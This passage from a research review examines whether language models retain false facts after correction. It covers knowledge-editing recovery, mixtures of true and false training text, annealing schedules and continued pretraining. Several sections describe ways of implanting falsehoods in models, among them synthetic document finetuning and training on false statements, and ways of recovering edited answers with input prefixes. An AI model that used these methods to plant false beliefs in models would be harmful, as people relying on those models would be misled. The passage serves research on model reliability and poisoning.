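The false answer appeared for 66.3% of these facts, and the true answer also appeared for more than half of those. Learning the true answer therefore often failed to remove the false one.

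The training contradicted the facts only indirectly, though, which may have helped the old answers survive. In the first phase, the model memorizes pairs such as "Germany [X] Paris", where [X] is a meaningless token. In the second, it trains on ordinary questions about a sample of the facts and learns that [X] stands for "capital". For the other facts, the false answer never follows an ordinary question during training. The scoring also counts an answer that appears anywhere in the generated text, so a rambling reply that names both cities could count as giving both answers.

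After training on false versions of facts it had not originally known, the model still gave the right answer for 7.1% of them. It can't have learned those answers from the training text. It may have learned to give an answer of the right type, as in the experiment by Palit and colleagues, or its replies may just vary a lot. Either could also explain some of the true answers that apparently survived. A matched clean control would help to check this, but the experiment didn't include one.

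The gradient is the same whichever answer is true, so the reversal of true and false matters mainly because it changes the starting point. A fact from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of documents, and many related facts support it. An injected falsehood usually has less support. The 37.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a falsehood would survive a correction.

### Looking for the competing answers inside the network

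In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a model that has learned two answers to the same question. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They continued pretraining four small models on all the biographies together, so neither answer was older. They also trained clean models without the second biographies.

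To follow a prediction through the network, they used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of the conflicted and clean models became more certain at the same pace through the middle layers. From layer 40, the clean model became still more certain, while the entropy of the conflicted model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of two equally likely answers. The conflicted model may simply have matched the equal numbers of the two biographies, which minimizes the training loss. The other three models showed a similar late split.

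The team then intervened in the late layers and measured how often they could make a model that gave the second answer give the first instead. Their most precise interventions changed a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They selected heads that contributed strongly to only one of the two answers, then either switched off those that favored the second answer or multiplied the output of those that favored the first by five. They repeated this with real-world facts from the DynamicQA dataset, using contexts they had altered to conflict.

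| Model | Invented facts: silencing | Invented facts: amplifying | Real-world facts: silencing | Real-world facts: amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.9% | 98.3% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.0% | 98.8% | 40.9% | 73.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.7% | 97.0% | 20.3% | 55.5% |

The silencing results are the best evidence in the study that a model can keep both answers. Silencing a head adds no information, so when Ukopnwm appears after the heads supporting Ohfgrgr are silenced, it must come from the rest of the network. The amplification results are harder to interpret, because the team chose heads that were already raising the probability of the answer they wanted. The dataset had only 25 universities, and perhaps the same procedure could make a model name any of them. Steering the model towards a university that neither of the person's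 biographies mentions would test this.

Pham and colleagues also copied activations from the clean model into the conflicted one. Copying those of a single attention layer changed the answer in 21% to 67% of the invented cases, depending on the model, and in 14% to 43% of the real ones. But the clean model had learned only the first answer, so the copied activations could have supplied that answer.

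In every model, the answer was harder to change in real-world conflicts than in invented ones. Pham and colleagues found fewer heads that served only one answer in the real-world conflicts, which they attribute to the uncontrolled mix of both answers in the original pretraining data. They also looked for a common mechanism by intervening only on heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts. This changed the answer in 5% to 52% of the invented cases and 3% to 29% of the real ones. They think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the two answers and the stronger signal determines which one the model gives. But their search was coarse, and they did not intervene on the MLP layers, the network's other main components, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

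### Old answers after an update

Studies of knowledge editing follow the order of a correction more closely, because researchers give a trained model a new answer and then check whether the old one remains. But the new answer is usually false in these studies too, and many editing methods calculate a change to the weights of one or a few layers instead of training the model on text.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, examined two such methods, ROME and MEMIT. They trained a single mask, which sets selected weights to zero, to reverse many different edits. Removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used to train the mask. When they applied a mask while making new edits with ROME, the success rate of those edits fell from 98% to 38%.

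Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer. Later attention layers respond to this signal, while the MLP layers after the edit behave similarly for the old and new answers. They conclude that the edits suppress the original facts without erasing them. This is plausible for these methods, which leave most of the network unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about training on text, which can change every layer.

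Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the weights. They trained 16 input vectors that, when placed before a question, made an edited model give its original answers on 1,000 facts. When they tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts, across three models and five editing methods, the top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of them. With a prefix of ordinary tokens, which a user could type, the match rate was 49.0%.

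Sixteen vectors trained on other facts can't contain the answers for 1,000 new ones, so the information must have been in the edited weights in some form. But the vectors did more than reverse the edits. In unedited models, they raised average factual recall from 35.8% to 55.1%. They also reduced the measured contribution of the MEMIT edits by 64% to 87%, with similar reductions whether or not the old answer came back. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that recovering an answer does not show that the original knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

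The evidence on ordinary fine-tuning is thinner. Xie and colleagues placed a short text before each question, and the old answer came back in 49% of cases when the text was a Wikipedia summary of that answer, 31% when it repeated the answer, and 29% when it was a question containing the answer. These rates overstate the problem because the team built the test set from cases in which such prompts had worked. All three texts mention or describe the old answer, so a model that had never learned it might still copy it. The team did find attention heads in later layers that helped bring the old answer back.

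Nguyen and colleagues used paraphrased questions instead. After one update to Qwen3-4B with small add-on weight matrices, the model still gave the outdated answer to between 3.57% and 9.81% of the paraphrases, depending on the dataset. These rates are much lower, and the method is closer to ordinary training. But the rates include only answers the model wrote, so they would miss an old answer that it ranked second.

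### Recovering an answer or working it out

An old answer can also return because the model works it out again from other facts. Suppose a model has been taught that France's capital is Berlin, but still places the Élysée Palace in Paris and the French president in the Élysée Palace. A suitable prompt could lead it back to Paris even if the direct link between France's capital and Paris is gone. The experiments by Holmov, Baser and their colleagues don't rule this out, because most of the original answers were facts from pretraining, where the model had also learned many related facts.

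Invented facts largely avoid this problem, because nothing else a model has read implies that Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm. But Pham and colleagues taught both universities at the same time. O'Neill and colleagues taught invented facts one after another and found traces of the lost ones in the log-probabilities, but their later facts did not contradict the earlier ones. A more decisive experiment would teach a model an invented answer, train it on a contradictory one until the first disappears, and then try to recover the first. The same recovery method would have to fail on a model that had never learned the first answer.

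Some evidence suggests that a model could distinguish such answers by when it learned them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about different named entities, one set after another. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activity then distinguished entities learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy. This worked even for entities left out of the classifier's training, and differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain it. None of the sets contradicted each other, so the experiment doesn't show that models use this signal to choose between an old answer and a new one.

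A corrected falsehood may be harder to recover than the true answers in the editing studies, because the model usually has fewer related facts from which to reconstruct it. That would depend on how the model learned the falsehood. The cake-baking documents of Slocum and colleagues, for example, gave a false oven temperature along with consequences and supporting details. A correction that changes only the temperature could leave those details in place, and the model might use them to reconstruct the old answer.

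## How the amount, variety and order of evidence decide which version wins

Late training text often contains both the true and the false version of a claim. The gradient calculation in the previous section implies that a model trained on such a mixture should give each answer a probability close to its share of the statements. Experiments broadly support this, but the outcome also depends on whether the false statements agree with each other, how well they fit what the model has already learned, how varied they are and, in some cases, which version came last.

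### How many statements support each version

Churina and colleagues varied the proportions of true and false statements. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible wrong answer. For the fact that the cheetah is the fastest animal, the wrong answer was the tiger. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Then they continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on these statements alone.

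| False share of the statements | Responses giving the false answer, all models | Mean lead of the true answer, 3-billion-weight model | Lead if the model matched the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 55–64% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 55–64% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The third column is the margin for the first token of the answer, which is the difference between the two answers' logits at the last layer. The last column is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the false share.

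The more false statements the models saw, the more often they gave the false answer. Between 25% and 35% of responses matched neither version, and this share hardly changed with the mixture, so the training mostly moved responses from one version to the other. The paper's abstract says that more than 55% of responses were false when at least half the mixture was false, but its detailed results support that figure only for mixtures that were at least 90% false. At 50%, the mean margin favored the falsehood even though fewer than a third of responses did. A minority of the 52 facts could have caused this by reversing strongly, and results did vary widely between facts.

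Model size had little effect on how many answers flipped, although the largest model had the highest rate. Size may have more effect on how hard a flipped answer is to reverse. Churina and colleagues copied the internal state of a clean model into a model trained on falsehoods, one layer at a time, and restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well when the model preferred the false answer more strongly, and that correlation was stronger in the 3-billion-weight model than in the smallest one.

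Preferences often stayed stable over many checkpoints and then reversed quickly. Churina and colleagues suggest that false associations stay latent until exposure reaches a threshold. But the number of flipped preferences can jump even if the margins behind them decline smoothly, because a fact counts as flipped only when its margin crosses zero. With purely false text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps of four passages each, which is fewer than 80 passages per fact.

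Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their false answers. Up to step 300, the models gave coherent but false reasons, for example that helium has four protons. After step 1,000, they still gave the false answers, but their reasons became repetitive loops or fragments. The team concludes that the training rewrote internal representations as well as output probabilities. However, long training on short, repetitive text could also cause the loops, whether or not the text is true. The Llama model that Tian and Rizoiu trained only on true capitals also ended up repeating itself.

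The experiment shows that a modest amount of text seen late in training can displace a well-established truth. The loss function does not distinguish true text from false, so late true statements should also be able to displace an early falsehood, perhaps more easily, because the falsehood usually has less support.

However, the conditions strongly favored the late text. After pretraining, the models trained only on statements about the 52 facts, whereas in a real corpus a few dozen documents among billions might correct an error. A popular misconception also tends to recur in later text, so the true version might make up only half of the new statements. The experiment also didn't vary the order. Pretraining always came first, and the later true and false statements were mixed together, so the late text may have won because it was concentrated rather than because it was late.

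### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Churina and colleagues used the same wrong answer in every false statement about a given fact, but real wrong answers to a question often differ. Suppose half of a model's training text gives the right answer to a question and the other half is split evenly among four wrong ones. A model that matches these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. It will usually write the right answer, even though the wrong answers together have the same probability.

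Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favors the truth beyond this splitting of the false vote. The experiments trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random. In others, one false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type. Krestnikov then added up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

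share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A model that only matches the proportions of correct and wrong solutions in its training text gives the correct solution exactly 50% of the probability, however many forms the errors take. With 86 million weights and random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0%. Comparing it only with the one wrong solution in the training text gave 77.6%, because that comparison leaves out the probability of all the other wrong solutions. Against a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and nearly all of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter.

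Larger models, tested on new problems, showed the same pattern:

| Wrong solutions in training | 418 million weights | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Varied, but predictable from the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

In the third row, each wrong result was a product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and a digit in the problem determined which offset. A model can learn this pattern, even though the errors look scattered. With these errors, the correct share fell below 50%, though this may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false system. A model with 474 million weights still assigned the correct solution 65% of the probability when it was compared only with the false solution that fit the pattern.

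So training on a mixture gives the truth only a modest advantage over unpredictable errors, and usually none over a consistent false rule. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct solution then had a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-weight model, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper argued that models favor the truth because a true system is easier to compress than a collection of errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the evidence for that argument, since most of the apparent effect came from false answers being split among different errors.

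The consistency of errors matters more when they outnumber the truth. With four different random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20% of the text, but the model gave them 36% of the probability. When one false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% when the rule supplied 80%. The two results use different measures, but they suggest that a model can retain a truth that is in the minority when the errors are scattered, but not when they all follow one false rule.

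The same was true of ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs using a fixed set of substitutions, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. These models had no earlier training, so nothing else they had learned could favor the real version, whereas a pretrained model has already learned many facts that conflict with the Eiffel Tower being in Japan.

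This means that a mistake that varies from page to page, such as a garbled date, should be easier to correct than a myth that every page repeats in the same form. The injected answers in most experiments are like the myth, so these experiments may underestimate how easily later text corrects accidental errors.

### Plausibility

Slocum and colleagues mainly studied how a falsehood fits with the rest of a model's knowledge. They used synthetic document finetuning, which teaches a model a claim by training it on documents that treat the claim as true. The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and writes and revises thousands of examples. For each false claim, the team trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these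 documents (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They compared 24 claims in four classes. The last column gives the results of a separate test of whether a linear classifier could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller Llama model's internal activity.

| Class of false claim | Example | When challenged | Detected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
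| Events after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly persisted | None |
| Events before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly persisted | Two of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly persisted | Yes |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

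In one direct challenge, the team told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced its agreement with the implanted claims. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions over four turns, and the models often argued back, citing supporting details from the synthetic documents. When the same claims came from a system prompt instead of training, models often abandoned them under this pressure.

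Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's agreement with implanted falsehoods. Researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, then told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other facts it knew, using up to 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice for baking cakes and still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. A model can therefore know enough to question a falsehood and still not correct it, which suggests that knowing related true facts is a poor substitute for training on the true claim itself.

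The best predictor of how well a false claim could be implanted was the probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. It explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility were much less predictive. By the same reasoning, a true claim should be easiest to restore when the misled model still assigns it substantial probability, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this because they did not correct the falsehoods they implanted.

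Churina and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since common and concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. The studies' different measures may partly explain the difference. Churina and colleagues compared two short answers, and a model can learn to write "tiger" for "cheetah" without revising anything else about animals. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a claim survived criticism and affected other answers. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much more of what a model has learned than one wrong trivia answer does.

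### Quantity and variety

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500 to 40,000 documents. Models typically began to agree with a false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and additional documents helped with egregious claims. Churina and colleagues saw preferences begin to shift after far less text, about 80 passages per fact. But Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, mixed the documents with web pages, changed the weights only through small add-on matrices, and taught detailed stories rather than single answers. The two results don't establish a general ratio of true to false documents at which one version wins.

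Repeating a smaller set of documents could replace some of the new ones, at least for plausible claims. For one egregious claim, agreement was 50% after training on 2,000 unique documents and 80% after training on 40,000, with the smaller set repeated so that the number of training steps was the same.

Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents barely changed a model's answers to direct questions about a claim, but greatly increased the claim's influence on related questions and practical tasks. They kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that varied later text preserves earlier facts better than repeated statements do.

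If true claims behave the same way, a correction made up of near-identical sentences could teach the model to answer a direct question correctly while it still relies on the falsehood in other contexts. Repeating "The capital of France is Paris" 40,000 times trains the model on one sentence, whereas documents about embassies, elections and train timetables also train it to use the fact.

The team also started with a poor set of documents, which contained vague passages, contradictions and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and revised one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and direct improved results substantially, while making them look realistic mattered much less. A web page that mentions a correction in passing, or hedges it, may therefore have little effect even if it is well written.

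### Which version comes last

A model could favor the more recent of two claims if it had some record of when it learned them. The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that such a record exists, because a classifier could distinguish facts the model learned early from those it learned late. The facts were about famous people under random aliases and were split into six groups. Some of this record survived when the team trained the model for another 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on all six groups mixed together. The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the first group from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

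Training the model again on an early group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the scale, so the signal mostly reflects the latest exposure rather than the first. The model could also be fine-tuned to name which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was correct for 79.8% of the aliases not used in that fine-tuning.

None of this shows that a model prefers recent claims, because the groups did not contradict each other. The signal also seems to be attached mainly to the person rather than to each statement about them. When every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, the classifier identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that weak signal. A correction about France's capital mentions France, as the falsehood did, so the model could not use a signal attached to France to determine which answer was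 newer.

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) came closer to testing the effect of order. They generated 1,000 records for each of 25,000 invented people, covering 2000 to 2024. A person's employer changed about ten times. They trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled.

Models trained on records in chronological order performed best on the values they had seen most recently and poorly on earlier years, while models trained on shuffled records did reasonably well on all years. A person's employer stayed the same for about 90 of their 1,000 records on average, so in the chronological runs a short recent stretch outweighed a much larger amount of older text.

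The year at the start of a record barely helped the chronological models predict the employer. In their training, consecutive records of the same person agreed about 99% of the time, compared with about 20% after shuffling. Within a chronological stretch of training, knowing the year reduced uncertainty about a value by at most 0.01 bits, compared with 0.69 bits in a shuffled stretch. The models could therefore predict well by learning the current value and mostly ignoring the date.

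Zhao and Zhu next gave each model a new value for a fact and counted the training steps until it became more probable than the old one. The number of steps, N, roughly follows

N ≈ D / (η A ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the initial gap in log-probability between the old answer and the new one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. η is the learning rate, ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The gradient appears in this form because the training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by a similar amount at first, so the total gain from a step depends on that sum. For models trained without dates, the results were:

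| Model size | Steps after chronological training | Steps after shuffled training | Gap, chronological ÷ shuffled | Gradient, chronological ÷ shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million weights | 51 | 88 | 1.27 | 2.82 |
| 350 million | 50 | 116 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| 682 million | 49 | 118 | 1.10 | 2.40 |

Each step moved the chronological models further toward the new answer, although they started no closer to it. Across all versions of the experiment, they needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. Ordinary pretraining mixes pages from different years, so it resembles the slower case. Zhao and Zhu also gave Google's Gemma-2-9B a short extra round of training on recent records in chronological order. It then needed fewer steps for later updates than the original model did.

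The old employers were correct at the time, however, so this tests how a model handles changing facts rather than truth against error. The count of steps also stops when the margin crosses zero, which is far short of overwriting. Order does not affect everything equally, either. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes 99 fine-tuning runs on examples that taught skills rather than facts. Most of the runs trained on two sets of examples in one order, in the reverse order or shuffled together. For one pair, putting a particular set last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points over shuffling. The experimenters' method for predicting such effects failed for several other pairs.

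A direct test of order would train three copies of a model on the same true and false statements about the same subjects: one with the true statements last, one with the false statements last, and one with them shuffled. The total amount of evidence would be equal, so any difference between the first two copies would come from the order. The test would also have to separate the effect of order from that of the falling learning rate, since text seen late in training usually produces smaller weight updates.

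More recent claims do not always win in published models. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of state or chief executive. When a model gave the newer officeholder a reasonable probability on a dated question, it still favored the older one on the undated question in 4% to 10% of cases. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, though part of this recovery is expected because the team used dated questions to select the cases.

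Hossain and colleagues suspect that older holders have the advantage because they appear in more text, but they tested this only indirectly. A more recent fact also doesn't necessarily come later in training, because pretraining shuffles the documents. Adding a date to the prompt worked because the model had learned both names and something about when each applied. A simple falsehood was never true in any period, so a date might not help a model choose between Berlin and Paris.

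### Whether the source matters

When two claims have similar support, a model could use their sources to choose between them. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a test of this in fine-tuning. The training data contained contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots from two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. It also contained descriptions with no named source, which agreed with TechNews 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the time and with BusinessNews otherwise. When these unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews more often, the model learned to give TechNews's version. The data never stated which outlet was more reliable, so the model had to infer it.

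In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn to give more weight to text that looks reliable. Style may be one of the cues. Pham and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting information favored formal, well-written text with fewer spelling errors. This preference could help a correction in an encyclopedia compete with a rumor on a forum, but it would equally help a well-edited falsehood.

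Larger models also seem to agree more with reputable publishers. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM-2 models on claims from fact-checking articles. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight, rose from near chance in small models to as much as 80% in larger ones. But larger models learn more facts of every kind, so this doesn't show that the models used information about who published a claim.

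Repetition can outweigh a source's credibility, at least when the competing claims are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models contradictory information from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

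Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of training documents had little effect. They rewrote their synthetic documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all, and the models agreed with the false claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced agreement on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. All the new documents in this experiment supported the same claim, so credibility could still matter when reliable and unreliable sources contradict each other in the same training data, as TechNews and BusinessNews did.

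## What a late phase of curated or newer text does to earlier errors

During annealing, developers lower the learning rate and change the training text at about the same time. These changes can have opposite effects on a late correction. Curated text may state the truth more often than ordinary web pages do, but each statement changes the weights less at a lower learning rate.

### How annealing works

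Training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Under a cosine schedule, the rate then falls gradually for the rest of the run. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays constant for most of the run and falls only near the end. The gradient from each batch combines a direction that improves predictions in general with noise from the peculiarities of that batch. At a high learning rate, this noise keeps pushing the weights back and forth. Lowering the rate makes the steps smaller, which lets the weights settle.

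*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a simple way to change the text late in training. After pretraining, the developers resumed training on a curated mix and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. Developers put their best text last mainly because they have little of it and because models have less time to forget what they see near the end.

*MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small open model for European languages, gives the model's complete training schedule. Multiplying each phase's number of steps by its average learning rate gives a rough measure of how far that phase could move the weights. If every step covers the same number of tokens, using tokens instead of steps gives each phase the same share of the total.

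| Phase | Steps | Learning rate | Share of steps | Share of steps × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 6,000 | 0 to 0.0025 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| High constant rate | 40,000 | 0.0025 | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| Lower constant rate | 597,500 | 0.0005 | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| Decay, with 30% high-quality text | 71,500 | 0.0005 to 0 | 10.0% | 4.2% |

By this measure, the last tenth of the run makes up only 4.2% of the total, and the high-quality text in that tenth makes up about 1.3%. The first 46,000 steps make up about a quarter.

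The share is probably even smaller for Olmo 3 7B. Its learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the main midtraining stage then added 100 billion tokens. Even if the rate had jumped back to its peak and then fallen linearly to zero, midtraining would make up only about 1.6% of the two stages' combined total.

These shares are a poor guide to what the finished model retains, because later training partly undoes the effect of earlier text. In the midtraining run that Banaei and colleagues repeated, for example, early and late documents affected the finished model about equally, so a count of documents would have been a better guide. The calculation also ignores the size of the gradient, which is larger for a statement to which the model assigns a low probability.

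Most importantly, the shares are measured across all the training text, while a correction depends on the text about one claim. If a model was trained on three pages about a small town, all of them wrong, thirty correct pages during annealing could easily change its answer, even if annealing made up only 1% of the training text.

### Whether a low learning rate wastes the best text

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as a hidden weight on each piece of text, because it multiplies that text's gradient. Lowering it shrinks the noise in each update, but it equally shrinks the useful part. The team trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted so that the text with the highest quality scores came last. They also tried replacing the falling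 rate with a constant one and averaging the weights from the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. The average benchmark scores were:

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Putting the best text last helped only when the learning rate stayed high. The differences are small, but validation loss followed the same pattern, and the advantage of sorting shrank as the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value. Letting the rate fall only to about a third of its peak also helped. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model whose developers have since adopted the combination of sorted text, a constant late learning rate and averaging.

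*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on a related question. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving the mathematics for the end was best. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the decay started, the best choice was to keep the learning rate high when the new text arrived and decay it over only the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

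Other experiments also suggest that the very end of training is a poor place for the best text. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated text to the last 10% of training improved the average score when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly lowered it under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. For models trained with a learning rate that fell to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end.

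*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when the learning rate drops in steps, this low point can come well before the end of training. The experimenters retrained the model several times, placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of the run each time. The text helped most at the low point, where the learning rate is still high and the model has little time left to forget what it learns.

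The learning rate similarly affects how quickly a model switches to a single changed answer. When Zhao and Zhu cut the rate tenfold in their update test, the median number of steps before the new answer overtook the old one rose from 47 to 418 after chronological pretraining, and from 92.5 to 781 after shuffled pretraining. A correction that appears only a few times at the end of annealing might therefore fail to overtake the old answer, even though the same text would have done so earlier in training.

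### Curated text corrects only what it covers

Curated text can be selective, as Olmo 3's midtraining mix shows. By Ettinger and colleagues' token counts, about 19% of the mix is mathematics, 20% code, 14% synthetic questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning and 6% instructions. Web pages and science papers make up the remaining third. A common misconception about history may appear in a few of these documents or in none. If no document bears on it, annealing affects that falsehood only as any other unrelated training would.

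The midtraining mix affects what a model can recall. In trial runs from the same starting model, a model trained on a mix skewed towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on a group of question-answering and comprehension tests. A model trained on a mix skewed towards questions and answers scored 27.5 and 72.5. The two models probably differ in their factual errors too.

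Curated text can also contain errors. One widely used filter, which Luo and colleagues used to sort their data, scores a page by how closely it resembles an instruction dataset and popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so a clear, friendly explanation of a myth could score well. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions for part of their question set, so a mistaken comment could lead to a wrong answer in the key. Errors in a public mix can also spread to other models trained on it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers reused the Olmo 3 mix.

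Benchmark gains don't show that midtraining corrected earlier errors. When Ettinger and colleagues annealed a model on 5 billion tokens of the Reddit questions plus other text, it scored about three points higher on MMLU than one annealed on the same amount of web text alone. The model may have corrected errors, learned new facts or become better at multiple-choice questions. A lower loss doesn't show correction either. MiniLingua's loss dropped sharply during the decay phase, and its developers attribute this to the high-quality text, which is easier to predict.

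None of these annealing studies planted a falsehood before the late phase and tested for it afterwards. That test would need at least three copies of a model that had learned the same falsehood. One copy would anneal on curated text that includes the true statements, another would anneal on curated text that never mentions them, and a third would train on the true statements without lowering the learning rate. Each copy would also need a counterpart that was never taught the falsehood.

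### Training on newer web pages

Facts that have changed offer a natural test because newer pages contradict what the model learned earlier. The test is imperfect because an outdated answer was once true and probably has more support in the training data than an injected falsehood.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six models on educational web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends. They used either a selection of the highest-scoring pages (6 billion tokens) or a broader selection (40 billion tokens). They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for questions about events before and after the cutoff.

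| Model | True or false: before | True or false: after | Multiple choice: before | Multiple choice: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that newer text adds knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of what a model knew before. On a combined score that gives each possible answer equal weight, five of the six models improved on both the older and the newer questions. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original models'. The team compared the curated selection with the broader one on three models, and it did about as well on two of them.

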